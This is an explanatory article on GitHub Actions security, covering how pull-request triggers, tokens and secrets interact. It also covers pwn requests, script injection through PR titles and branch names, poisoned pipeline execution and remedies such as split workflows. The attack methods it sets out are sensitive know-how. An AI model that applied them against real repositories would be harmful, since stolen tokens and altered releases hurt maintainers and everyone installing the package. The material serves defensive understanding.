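# Privilege boundaries between pull-request code and CI workflow definitions

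## How a pull request becomes a CI run

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically each time someone changes it. When a programmer submits a change to the service that hosts a project's source code, the service starts a machine that builds the changed code, runs the project's tests and reports whether they passed. Reviewers learn early if a change breaks something, without running anything themselves. However, the machine executes code that nobody on the project has accepted yet, and some machines in a CI system hold credentials that the author of the change does not have.

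Projects therefore need a boundary between the code in a pull request and the workflow definitions. A pull request is a proposal to change the project, and on a public project almost anyone may submit one. Workflow definitions are the files in which the project's owners specify what CI runs, when it runs and with which credentials. The owners intend to let a proposer supply code for testing, but not to let them choose what runs with credentials such as the password to the project's release channel.

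GitHub added a CI service, GitHub Actions, in 2019. By July 2022, all of the hundred most-starred GitHub repositories had adopted it, according to *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022).

### Repositories, forks and pull requests

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every file in it. Each entry in that history is a commit, a change to one or more files that carries its author's name, a short message and a 40-character identifier. A branch is a parallel version of the project inside the same repository. Programmers work on branches so that unfinished changes don't affect the main version, which is kept on the default branch, usually named "main". Merging applies the changes on one branch to another, and pushing sends commits from a programmer's own computer to the repository on GitHub. Every GitHub user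 has read access to a public repository, but pushing to it requires write access.

Someone without write access to a repository can contribute by making a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. They push commits to the fork and then open a pull request, which asks the owners of the original, called the base repository, to merge those commits. People with write access often skip the fork and open the pull request from a branch of the base repository. GitHub's *About collaborative development models* calls the first arrangement the "fork and pull" model, which is popular in open source because newcomers can start work without asking anyone. It calls the second the "shared repository" model, which is more common among small teams on private projects. A public project can use both, so a stranger's pull request and a colleague's appear in the same list and look much the same,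 although only the colleague has write access to the base repository.

### Workflow files, runners and credentials

A workflow file is a text file, written in the settings format YAML, that lives in the folder `.github/workflows` of a repository. It names one or more triggers, the events that start it, such as the opening of a pull request or the publication of a release. Below the triggers come one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps. A step is either a shell script, meaning commands of the kind one would type into a terminal, or an "action", a reusable piece of code that somebody has packaged for others. The following file, shortened from a sample in GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, tests a JavaScript project on every pull request:

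```yaml
name: test
on: pull_request
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
```

The first step fetches the code, the second installs the packages the project needs, and the third runs the tests with `npm test`. That command runs whatever the project's settings file, `package.json`, defines as "test", so a person who can edit `package.json` can change what this workflow does without editing the workflow file.

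A runner is the machine that executes a job. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, and owners who want other hardware can connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners. All the steps of a job share one runner, so a test step can use the files that a build step produced. Sharing a runner also lets a hostile program in one step tamper with what the next step uses.

Runs often need to act on outside systems, so they carry two kinds of credential. One is the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and GitHub creates a new one at the start of every job. It lets the job act only on the repository that contains the workflow, within the run's permissions. The token expires when the job finishes, which on GitHub's own runners is after six hours at most.

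The other kind is a secret, a stored credential such as a password for a cloud provider or a token for publishing packages. Owners can store secrets for a whole organisation, for one repository or for an environment, which is a named deployment target. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. The runner also blanks out secrets that a job prints to its log, which guards against accidental exposure but doesn't stop a program that has the secret from sending it to another computer.

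### An example repository

The examples all use one imaginary project, a public JavaScript library that programmers install from a package registry. Its repository has three workflow files. The test workflow is the one printed above. The labelling workflow checks which files a new pull request changes and attaches a label such as "documentation", so it needs permission to write to the pull request. The release workflow runs whenever someone publishes a release. It builds the library and uploads it to the registry using the project's only secret, a package-publishing token.

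The people around the repository differ in what they may do:

- The *contributor* is an outsider with a fork and no write access.
- The *developer* has write access, and so can push branches to the base repository, but does not hold the publishing token.
- The *maintainer* administers the repository, decides what to merge and is entitled to publish the library.
- The *coding agent* is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and opens pull requests on tasks that one of the others delegates to it. Its powers depend on the access that they give it.

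### From the opened pull request to the green check

Suppose the contributor pushes a bug fix to the fork and opens a pull request. GitHub first creates a temporary merge commit containing the library as it would look if the maintainer accepted the change immediately. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this commit as a simulation of the merged repository. If the change conflicts with newer edits on the default branch, GitHub can't create the commit, and the test workflow does not start until someone resolves the conflict.

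Opening a pull request creates an event, and every event has an associated commit, in this case the merge commit. According to GitHub's *Workflows*, GitHub searches the `.github/workflows` folder in that commit and starts each workflow whose trigger matches the event. The run uses the same version of the workflow file, so if the contributor's change edits the test workflow, the edited version runs. For other triggers, GitHub takes the file from elsewhere.

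A maintainer may have to approve the run before it starts if this is the contributor's first pull request to the project. Malicious code in the run can steal little because, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a `pull_request` run for a fork gets a read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN` and no other secrets. The runner fetches the merge commit, so the tests run on the contributor's branch merged with the base branch. It then installs the packages and runs `npm test`.

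Every program returns a number called an exit code to the operating system when it ends. By convention, zero means success, and GitHub reports zero as "success" and any other code as "failure". GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* describes this rule for packaged actions. The result appears on the pull request as a check, with a green tick for success. If the contributor pushes another commit, GitHub creates a new merge commit and starts a new run.

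The maintainer can make the test a required check, so nobody can merge the pull request through the ordinary route until the test passes on the latest commit. Here it passes, and the maintainer reads the change, merges it and publishes a release some days later. Publishing the release is a separate event that starts the release workflow, which, unlike the test run, has the publishing token.

### Three questions and a working rule

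The contributor's code has now run twice, first on a machine with almost no privileges and then, after the merge, on one that could publish the library to all its users. Whether a run is safe depends on who wrote the workflow file, who wrote the code it executes, and what credentials the run holds.

Anyone who could have changed a workflow's text before the run began must count as having written it. A contributor who leaves the test workflow alone now may rewrite it later, and GitHub will start the new version in the same way. The code a run executes also includes more than program files. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* lists build scripts, dependencies and configuration files among the places where a contributor can put commands, because ordinary build and test tools execute what they find in them.

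For the example repository the answers are these:

| Run | Workflow file | Code executed | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, on the contributor's pull request | Contributor can change it | Contributor's | Read-only token, no secrets |
| Labelling, on the same pull request | Maintainer's, from the default branch | Maintainer's | Token that can write to the repository |
| Release | Maintainer's, as merged | Everything merged so far, with its dependencies | Publishing token |

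As a working rule, **a run is unsafe if someone who lacks its privileges can decide what it executes.** The test run passes because, although the contributor decides everything it executes, they gain almost no access, since anyone can read a public repository. The labelling run holds a token that the contributor lacks, but it passes because it treats the pull request as data, reading a list of file names and executing none of the contributor's code. GitHub gives labelling as a legitimate use of a privileged run, meaning a run with secrets, a write-capable token or other access that the person who triggers it may lack.

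Trouble comes from combining the two. Suppose the tests need a password for a private package registry, so the maintainer moves them into a workflow of the labelling kind, where secrets are available. The workflow file still comes from the default branch, and the contributor cannot change it. In GitHub's example of this mistake, the workflow fetches the pull request's code and then runs `make test`. The `make` program reads its instructions from a file called the Makefile, which now comes from the pull request. The maintainer wrote the workflow, but it runs the contributor's code with access to the repository's secrets, which breaks the rule. Fetching that code does no harm until `make test` executes it. Security researchers call this kind of attack a pwn request.

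The rule concerns a person's access, not their character. The developer may be a valued colleague but does not hold the publishing token. If the developer could push a branch whose workflow reads that token, the run would be unsafe for the same reason as the contributor's. The maintainer gains nothing by editing the release workflow because they are already entitled to publish the library.

The release run is a difficult case because it executes code the contributor wrote with access to the publishing token. It satisfies the rule only if we treat the maintainer, by merging that code, as having taken over the decision to run it. How much protection this provides depends on how carefully the maintainer reviewed the code.

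Reaves, Kapravelos and Machiry, with colleagues, analysed 447,238 GitHub workflows and named four security properties that any CI system must have: admittance control, execution control, code control and access to secrets. These overlap most clearly with the three questions on code and secrets. The questions have the advantage that a reader can apply them to a single run using only the workflow file and the repository's settings.

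### Credentials and results

An obvious risk of letting a proposer influence a run is that they can misuse its credentials. With the repository's write-capable token, an attacker can alter the project for as long as the job lasts. A stolen publishing token is worse because it keeps working after the run ends, until it expires or someone revokes it, and because it lets the attacker reach everyone who installs the library.

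The second is the meaning of the result. A green tick shows that a command ended with exit code zero, and whoever writes the command can make it end that way. The contributor could delete a failing test, or redefine "test" in `package.json` as a command that does nothing and succeeds. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a job skipped because of a condition in the workflow file also reports "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even when the check is required. People with write access can set the state of any check in the repository directly. Owners can restrict this by requiring a particular check to come from a particular app, such as GitHub Actions, but that establishes only which system reported the result, not what the system ran.

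The test run on the contributor's pull request is safe under the working rule, but its result is only as reliable as the commands it runs, and the pull request can change those commands. Withholding secrets doesn't prevent this. The pull request lists every changed file, so a maintainer who reads the list will see an edit to the workflow or to `package.json`. A maintainer who looks only at the tick will miss the edit and may merge code that no test has examined. The next release run will then execute that code with the publishing token.

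## Which triggers trust which workflow file

The `on:` line of a workflow file names the trigger. The trigger determines which commit GitHub takes the workflow file from and which credentials the run may hold. Two workflows with identical steps can therefore carry very different risks if their triggers differ.

Five triggers matter most for pull requests:

- `pull_request` starts a run when someone opens a pull request or adds commits to it.
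- `pull_request_target` starts on the same occasions but runs the owners' version of the workflow.
- `workflow_run` starts one workflow when GitHub queues or finishes a run of another.
- `issue_comment` starts a run when someone writes, edits or deletes a comment on an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) or in the main conversation of a pull request.
- `push` starts a run when someone pushes commits to the repository itself.

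Most runs come from `push` and `pull_request`. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) counted 213,640 runs in 742 repositories, excluding those triggered by bots, and found that `push` accounted for 36.0% and `pull_request` for 35.8%. Timed schedules made up 18.6%, GitHub's automated services 3.0%, and all other triggers less than 7%. The rarer triggers still need attention because some of them let an outsider start a run that holds credentials. In a November 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned that a handful of triggers "let a stranger on the internet start a workflow" that may have access to secrets.

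### The triggers compared

The table shows what each trigger gives a run in a public repository with ordinary settings. A "same-repository" pull request comes from a branch of the base repository, so its author normally has write access. The cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, that one run saves and later runs reuse.

| Trigger | Workflow file | Default checkout | Token | Secrets | Cache | Human approval |
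|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Merge commit | Merge commit | Read-only | None | Reads the default branch's, writes to its own | By default, for first-time contributors |
| `pull_request`, same repository | Merge commit | Merge commit | Can write | Yes | Reads the default branch's, writes to its own | No |
| `pull_request_target`, either kind | Default branch | Default branch | Can write | Yes | Read-only | No |
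| `workflow_run` | Default branch | Default branch | Can write | Yes | Read-only after a fork's pull request | No rule documented |
| `issue_comment` | Default branch | Default branch | Can write | Yes | Read-only | No rule documented |
| `push` | Pushed commit | Pushed commit | Can write | Yes | Read and write | No |

The commits listed for each trigger come from GitHub's reference page on events, and the cache column follows the rules in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

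Write access is the upper limit for the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. In a new personal repository, the token can by default only read the repository's contents and packages, and a workflow that needs more access must declare it under a `permissions` key in its file. GitHub points out that anyone with write access to the repository can edit that key. On a same-repository pull request, GitHub runs the edited file, so the developer can raise the token's rights and use them in the same pull request.

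Some pull requests from inside the repository don't fit the same-repository row. GitHub applies the fork restrictions to pull requests from Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates. When a workflow opens a pull request with its own `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the resulting `pull_request` runs wait until someone with write access approves them.

Two kinds of pull request comment are easy to confuse because they look alike on the page, but they trigger runs with very different privileges. A comment in the main conversation raises the `issue_comment` event, which starts the owners' workflow with secrets available. A comment on a specific line of the changed code raises `pull_request_review_comment`, for which GitHub takes the workflow from the merge commit and restricts forks as it does under `pull_request`.

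GitHub now also holds public-repository runs that it considers suspicious, whatever their trigger, until someone with write access approves them. According to ilSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale*, GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies these runs, so owners can't count on this safeguard to catch a particular attack.

### Why GitHub runs a stranger's workflow file

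An outsider's pull request can supply the workflow file, despite the apparent risk, because some changes to a project need a matching change to its CI. If a bug fix needs a newer version of the JavaScript runtime, for example, the old test workflow would fail on good code. Taking both the workflow and the code from the merge commit keeps them consistent.

GitHub assumes that a workflow file from a fork may be hostile, so it gives the fork's `pull_request` run only a read-only token and no other secrets. The same limits apply to `pull_request_review` and `pull_request_review_comment` events. These limits don't depend on the workflow file's contents, so the contributor can't lift them by editing the file.

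A contributor can still use up computing time. They can also read the cache, because a fork's `pull_request` run can restore files that earlier runs saved. GitHub's *Dependency caching* therefore tells owners never to store secrets in the cache.

Self-hosted runners are the larger gap. GitHub restricts the credentials it issues to a run, but not access to passwords the owners left on their own machine or to the internal network it is connected to. GitHub warns that anyone who can fork a repository and open a pull request, which usually means anyone with read access, can compromise a self-hosted runner. An attacker may then reach other jobs' credentials on the same machine, including tokens with write access. Pull requests from forks are as safe as they appear in the table only if each job gets a clean machine.

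Owners of private repositories can loosen these restrictions by letting pull requests from forks run workflows, giving those runs a token with write access, or sending them every secret. When GitHub introduced these settings in August 2020, it explained that many customers already controlled who could fork their private code and were comfortable with the arrangement. Under the working rule, sending the secrets is safe only if everyone with a fork is entitled to use them, and someone who is allowed to read the code may not be.

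For a same-repository pull request, GitHub also takes the workflow from the merge commit but does not impose the fork restrictions. The developer can push a branch with an edited test workflow, open a pull request and have the new version run with access to the repository's secrets. The `push` trigger allows the same thing without a pull request, because GitHub takes the workflow from the pushed commit even if the branch is unmerged. In both cases, GitHub trusts anyone with write access. In the example repository, this lets the developer use the publishing token, which they are not entitled to. Owners can limit this by keeping the token in an environment that only certain branches can use.

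### Why `pull_request_target` exists

Under the fork restrictions, a workflow that ran on a contributor's pull request could not label it or comment on it, because both actions need a token with write access. GitHub gave this as its reason for adding `pull_request_target` in August 2020. The new trigger had the same filters as `pull_request` and received the same information about the pull request, but it took the workflow and the code from the base of the pull request instead of the merge commit.

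The argument for giving such a run secrets is that the contributor can't misuse them, because no code from the fork runs. The workflow file comes from a branch that only people with write access can change, and the checkout step fetches code from that same branch by default.

The checkout is the weak step because a workflow's author can override its default with one extra line, as in GitHub's `make test` example.

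GitHub has been inconsistent about whether this override is a misuse. The 2020 announcement mentions only labelling and commenting, and GitHub's reference page advises against the trigger for workflows that build or run a pull request's code. Yet GitHub's security guide states that the trigger was created because some workflows need to check out a fork's code with elevated trust. Its examples include coverage reports (which measure how much of the code the tests exercise) that require a private registry to produce. The announcement is better evidence of the original purpose because it dates from the launch, but a maintainer who read the guide could reasonably conclude that GitHub intended the trigger for running contributors' code.

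GitHub introduced `workflow_run` in the same announcement. It lets owners split the work between two workflows. An ordinary `pull_request` workflow runs the contributor's code without credentials and saves the results as a file (an artifact). When it finishes, a second workflow starts from the default branch, with secrets and a write-capable token, and uses those results for tasks such as posting a comment.

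The second workflow is safe only if it treats the artifact as untrusted data, because the contributor can rewrite the first workflow and put anything in the file. In GitHub's sample code for such a pair, the artifact carries the pull request number. The second workflow unpacks it outside the folder that may hold the job's own scripts, so that a planted file can't replace one of them, and stops if the contents are not a whole number. A malicious contributor could still supply the number of someone else's pull request, and the comment would appear there.

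By default, the second workflow starts whether or not the first succeeded. Its author can add a condition so that it continues only after a success, but this doesn't help much because a contributor who can rewrite the first workflow can make it succeed.

The `issue_comment` trigger is risky because anyone with a GitHub account can comment on most public projects. Some maintainers use it to start jobs by typing a command in a comment. These workflows have to check who wrote the comment, because the trigger does not require write access.

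### Protecting the credentials or the check

Of GitHub's two main pull-request triggers, `pull_request` withholds credentials from outside contributors but lets them edit the workflow that checks their code. `pull_request_target` prevents them from changing the workflow, but the run has credentials that a mistake by the workflow's author could expose.

Neither trigger meets all of the maintainer's needs. The example repository's test workflow, for instance, uses `pull_request`, so the contributor can rig the test result but gains no useful credentials by doing so.

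If the maintainer changes the trigger to `pull_request_target` but leaves the steps alone, the contributor can no longer edit the check. However, the checkout step now fetches the default branch, so `npm ci` and `npm test` run on code the maintainer has already accepted. This keeps the run secure, but the tests will pass even if the contributor's bug fix breaks the library, because they don't run the fix.

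To test the contributor's code, the maintainer would have to point the checkout at the contributor's commit, which would open the workflow to a pwn request. The maintainer would gain little by doing so, because the contributor could not delete a step from the workflow but could still use `package.json` to make the test step pass without running any tests.

`pull_request` is the better choice for ordinary tests, and the workflow file alone doesn't make the result trustworthy. A fixed workflow file gives much stronger protection when its steps don't run instructions from the repository being tested.

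The labelling workflow is one such case, because it only reads a list of file names. Running it under `pull_request_target` prevents the contributor from changing its instructions and gives it the write access it needs. The workflow also runs when the pull request conflicts with the default branch, whereas GitHub won't start `pull_request` workflows then. The maintainer should still limit the token to what labelling needs, so that any flaw in the workflow does less damage.

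If the maintainer moved labelling to `pull_request`, it would still work for the developer but would fail for the contributor, whose run gets a read-only token. Two workflows joined by `workflow_run` would work for both, but the second would have to handle an artifact that the contributor may have forged. For a task this simple, `pull_request_target` is easier to get right.

### The stale-branch flaw and the change of December 2025

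The argument for `pull_request_target` depends on the owners still trusting the workflow file that runs. For more than five years, GitHub took that file from the pull request's base branch, which is chosen by the person who opens the pull request. That person could pick any branch in the repository, including one nobody had touched for years, and so could run a workflow file the owners no longer trusted.

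Suppose the maintainer of the JavaScript library had run contributors' code under `pull_request_target`, then corrected the workflow on `main`. Before the correction, the maintainer had created a branch named `1.x` for fixes to an older version of the library, and that branch still contained the faulty workflow. An attacker could have opened a pull request against `1.x`, and GitHub would have run the old file with the repository's secrets. The maintainer would have believed the problem was solved, but it would have remained on every branch created before the correction.

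According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, attackers had exploited outdated workflows in this way on projects that had already fixed the default branch. The announcement gives no count and names no projects, so it doesn't show how common the attacks were.

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has taken both the workflow file and the default checkout for `pull_request_target` from the latest commit on the default branch, regardless of the pull request's base branch. `workflow_run` has used the default branch since its introduction. Maintainers can now fix a `pull_request_target` workflow for the whole repository by correcting it on the default branch, without also correcting it on old branches. The same update changed which branch GitHub checks against an environment's rules when deciding whether a pull request's workflow can access that environment's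 secrets.

The change can surprise owners who maintain several versions of a project. They can still limit a `pull_request_target` workflow to pull requests against certain branches, such as those starting with `releases/`, but the file that sets the limit must now be on the default branch. A workflow that used to read settings from the base branch will now read them from the default branch unless its author specifies otherwise. Older guides and some of GitHub's own settings pages still describe the trigger as running in the context of the base branch, which is out of date.

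The correction applies to only one trigger. A push to `1.x` still runs the workflow files on `1.x`, and a pull request against `1.x` still runs the `pull_request` workflows in its merge commit. This matters less for an outsider's pull request, because the fork restrictions apply whichever version of the file runs. But a developer with write access can still use an old branch to run an old workflow with secrets.

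People could still make the original mistake on the default branch after the change. GitHub's announcement repeated the warning that strangers' pull requests can trigger `pull_request_target` runs with access to secrets. GitHub later announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that it would block the trigger by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless owners explicitly allow it.

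### When a maintainer has to approve the run

On 22 April 2021, GitHub (2021) announced that a collaborator with write access must approve the workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request before they run. A longer post from the same day, *Helping maintainers combat bad actors* (GitHub, 2021), described this requirement as part of an effort to limit the effect of abuse on the community. Maintainers asked for more control, and that July GitHub (2021) added settings for choosing which contributors' runs need approval.

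For public repositories there are now three settings:

- *First-time contributors who are new to GitHub.* Approval applies only to people who are new to the service and have never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository.
- *First-time contributors.* Approval applies to anyone who has never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository. This is the default.
- *All external contributors.* Approval applies to everyone who is not a member or owner of the repository or a member of its organisation.

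GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the person whose action triggered the run. If either needs approval under the chosen setting, the run waits. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for more than 30 days.

An attacker can easily get around the default by first submitting a spelling fix. Once a maintainer merges it, the attacker's later pull requests start runs without approval. GitHub warns of this and notes that the harmless change may even be part of another person's pull request. In the example repository, the maintainer would approve the contributor's first test run and, after merging the bug fix, might never see the approval button for that person again.

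On GitHub's own runners this weakness does little harm, because the policy is meant to control who can use computing time, and the code can't reach the credentials anyway. On self-hosted runners approval is a security decision, because the code may damage or spy on a machine that the owners will use again. An owner who connects such a machine to a public repository should at least require approval for all external contributors, though one careless approval is still enough for harmful code to run.

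GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to review the changed files before approving a run, and to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows`. For the JavaScript library, the maintainer should read changes to `package.json` and any new dependencies as carefully as workflow edits, because `package.json` defines what `npm test` executes and a new dependency can include code that runs when `npm ci` installs it.

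A maintainer who approves a run is only agreeing to execute the code on a runner, and may still reject the pull request after seeing the results. The approval does not give a fork's run any secrets.

None of the three settings applies to `pull_request_target`. GitHub starts those workflows immediately because it considers the branch their instructions come from trusted. When a newcomer opens a pull request, the test run, which has almost nothing to steal, waits for the maintainer's approval, while a labelling run triggered by `pull_request_target` starts at once with a write token. This is harmless as long as the labelling workflow only reads file names. If it also checks out and builds the pull request, the newcomer's code runs with that token before anyone on the project has looked at the code.

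## Pwn requests: how untrusted code gains a trusted run's privileges

A pwn request is a pull request whose code a privileged run of the base repository executes. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a system.) Three conditions must all hold:

1. The run is privileged, so it has access that the proposer lacks.
2. The run fetches code that the proposer controls.
3. Something in the run executes that code.

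In 2021 GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research team, published an account of the flaw with examples based on workflows it had reported to maintainers. A pwn request requires all of the conditions to be met. In the JavaScript library, the contributor's test run executes the contributor's code but has no privileges, and the labelling run has privileges but fetches no code. Security Lab also found projects that had moved their tests to `pull_request_target` but left the checkout step at its default, which made the workflows useless as tests but not vulnerable.

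All three conditions hold in GitHub's `make test` example. Its workflow starts on `pull_request_target`, and the job has two steps:

```yaml
# Insecure
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
  with:
    ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
- run: make test
```

The `ref` line overrides the default checkout and fetches the newest commit on the contributor's branch. Checkout only writes the files to disk, so a hostile Makefile in that commit has no effect until `make test` runs its commands with the same access as the rest of the job.

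The checkout action now blocks this way of fetching a fork's pull request by default. According to GitHub, the block doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, such as `git fetch` or a downloaded artifact. Like `pull_request_target` workflows, those triggered by `issue_comment` or `workflow_run` are vulnerable if they fetch and run a fork's code.

The insecure workflow references no secrets, but an attacker can still steal the repository token from it. Security Lab explains that the token is in the runner's memory whether or not the workflow uses it, and that the checkout step by default also saves it to disk, where any program that runs later can read it. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, adds that GitHub removes from memory the secrets that a workflow doesn't reference. An attacker can therefore take the token and any secrets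 the workflow references, but not every secret in the repository. For the JavaScript library, this means an attacker can't take the publishing token directly as long as only the release workflow references it. However, an attacker with a write-capable repository token may be able to change the code that the next release publishes.

### What counts as execution

Execution is the hardest of the three conditions to judge. The trigger and the checkout are visible in the workflow file, but whether a tool runs what it reads depends on the tool. Lobacevski warned that the results of Security Lab's automated search for `pull_request_target` misuse needed more manual review for this reason.

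The table shows what happens when a step works on files from a pull request.

| Step | How the proposer's code can run |
|---|---|
| Installing packages (`npm ci`) | A package that the pull request adds can include scripts that npm runs during installation |
| Building (`make`, `docker`) | The tool follows instructions in a file from the pull request |
| Testing (`npm test`) | Tests are programs, and `package.json` defines the command that starts them |
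| Checking style (`stylelint`) | The tool loads plugins that its configuration file names |
| Using an action stored in the repository | The pull request can replace the action's files |
| Running a program from an artifact | The proposer's code may have produced the program |
| Searching for a word (`grep`) | It can't, because the tool treats the files as text |

Installing packages is easy to overlook because it comes before the tests and seems like preparation. An attacker may not even need to add a package. *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)*, a guide from the research lab of the security company BoostSecurity, notes that a configuration file can make npm fetch packages from a registry the attacker controls.

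The style check is a linter, a program that looks for untidy or suspicious code. Many linters can also run plugins, which a maintainer might reasonably not expect. Plugins are programs that add new rules, and the linter loads the ones listed in a configuration file in the folder it is checking. If that file came from the pull request, the contributor chooses which plugins run.

Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers from text descriptions, poses a similar risk. Teams often run its `plan` command on unreviewed code because it only previews the changes that `apply` would make. But `plan` also loads plugins, which can run commands on the machine. Palo Alto Networks' *Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)* (2023) points out that teams commonly give both commands the same credentials, although `plan` needs only read access.

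A maintainer who knows that the workflow file comes from the default branch may wrongly assume that actions stored in the repository do too. If a step refers to an action by its path in the working folder, and an earlier step has checked out the pull request's code into that folder, the runner uses the contributor's copy of the action.

Security Lab lists as safe searching the code, comparing two versions of it, and reformatting it and committing the result. But formatters, like linters, can load plugins, so reformatting is safe only if the formatter takes its settings from the maintainer or can't load code at all.

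BoostSecurity also describes a case in which no program from the pull request seems to run. Vale, a linter for prose, can leak secrets when a pull request supplies custom style rules and a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). It is therefore safer to ask whether a pull request can influence what a tool does with the run's access than whether it contains a program. SonarSource, a maker of code-scanning software, similarly tells developers to ask both whether the workflow executes the fetched code directly and whether that code can affect the run indirectly, for instance through a configuration file.

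A maintainer can reduce the risk by fetching the pull request into a separate subfolder and telling each tool which configuration file to use. BoostSecurity recommends both but says the subfolder blocks only some attacks. Neither measure makes it safe to run the contributor's tests, because running them executes the contributor's code regardless of which folder it is in.

### Script injection

A privileged workflow that never fetches a pull request can still run an outsider's commands if it inserts their text into a script. This is script injection, and it needs only a careless line such as this one:

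```yaml
- run: echo "${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

The line is meant to print the pull request's title. Before the shell starts, GitHub replaces the expression in braces with the title and saves the result as a temporary script. The shell then parses the title as part of the script, just like the text the maintainer wrote. If the title contains a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the text to be printed and the shell runs the command.

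GitHub's *Script injections* lists titles, descriptions, labels, branch names and email addresses among the fields that workflow authors should treat as untrusted. Lobacevski showed that a valid branch name can contain a working command, even though Git forbids spaces in branch names.

The remedy is to put the text into an environment variable, a named value that the shell looks up while the script is running:

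```yaml
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: echo "$TITLE"
```

GitHub no longer writes the title into the script, so the shell treats it as a value and prints it. Passing the title as an input to a packaged action also keeps it out of the workflow's script, but the action may mishandle it. Lobacevski found such a fault in an action that copied GitHub comments into Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Atlassian's action had its own template language, but the instructions in its documentation mistakenly used GitHub's expression syntax to insert the comment. GitHub inserted the comment first, and the action then evaluated any template code in it, so a commenter could run programs on the runner.

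Pwn requests and script injection need different fixes. Removing the checkout step prevents a pwn request but doesn't stop GitHub from pasting a title into a script. Passing the title through an environment variable fixes that, but it doesn't make a stranger's Makefile safe to run. The JavaScript library's labelling workflow isn't vulnerable to a pwn request as it stands, but adding the careless line above would make it vulnerable to script injection.

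### Poisoned pipeline execution

Security teams often use a broader term, poisoned pipeline execution, for attacks in which someone who can change or propose code makes a CI system run malicious commands. It is fourth on a list of ten CI risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023), an edition of the same list, distinguishes direct from indirect poisoning. In a direct attack, the attacker edits the file that defines the CI run. In an indirect attack, the attacker cannot edit that file, so they edit something it refers to, such as a Makefile, a test or a linter's configuration. The list calls either kind "public" if anonymous outsiders can carry it out.

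In a typical pwn request, an outsider changes what the owners' workflow runs without editing the workflow file, so the attack is both public and indirect. If the developer on the JavaScript library pushed a branch with a workflow rewritten to read the publishing token, that would be direct poisoning but not a pwn request.

The direct attack can reach more credentials. An attacker who writes the workflow can request any repository secret available to it, whereas an indirect attacker is limited to what the owners' workflow has already loaded. Palo Alto Networks makes the same point about Jenkins, a self-hosted CI server.

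Indirect attacks are harder to catch in review, because a project can require review of every change to `.github/workflows` and still miss a hostile edit to a script that a workflow calls. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* (Gazzillo, 2026) cites an attack that got around a review of the pipeline file by changing a deployment script. Guarding every script the workflows mention would take a lot of work and might still fail, because each script can call others.

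MITRE ATT&CK's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, covers both malicious branch names and `pull_request_target` combined with a checkout. The broad term helps in listing what can go wrong, but a maintainer needs to know which flaw a workflow has before fixing it.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than CI services. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

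Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and mixed up the two because it had no way to indicate which one it was using. A pwn request causes the same problem when a run follows the contributor's instructions using the owners' credentials.

Hardy also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler its extra permission. CI steps can go wrong in the same way. In the JavaScript library, `npm ci` and `npm test` are sensible steps for a contributor's code under `pull_request`, but they become dangerous if the maintainer runs them on that code in a workflow with secrets.

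The comparison with Hardy's compiler is inexact because the compiler ran only its own code, and the user supplied only a file name. In a pwn request, the attacker supplies a program that can use the run's credentials for anything they allow. The forged pull request number in the previous section is a closer match, because there a trusted workflow uses its own write access to post a comment wherever an outsider tells it to.

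Hardy decided against making the compiler check for forbidden file names, because the directory contained other sensitive files and someone could always add more. His solution was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, an object that both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. The user would provide the capability for the debugging output, and couldn't provide one for a file they weren't allowed to write to. Within a GitHub Actions job, by contrast, every program can try to use any credentials on the runner. Owners can get a similar separation by running the contributor's code in a job that has no valuable credentials.

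### Splitting the workflow

Security Lab's remedy is the pair of workflows joined by `workflow_run` that the previous section introduced. Suppose the maintainer of the JavaScript library wants every pull request to receive a comment stating how much of the code the tests exercise. The process would be as follows:

1. The contributor opens a pull request, which starts an ordinary `pull_request` workflow. It fetches the contributor's code, installs the packages and runs the tests with a read-only token.
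2. The workflow saves the coverage figure and the pull request number in a text file, uploads the file as an artifact and ends.
3. GitHub starts a second workflow through `workflow_run`. It takes this workflow from the default branch and runs it on a fresh machine with a token that can write comments.
4. The second workflow downloads the artifact and unpacks it into a temporary folder. It checks that the file contains a plausible percentage and a whole number, and stops if it doesn't.
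5. It puts the percentage into a sentence that the maintainer wrote and posts the comment.

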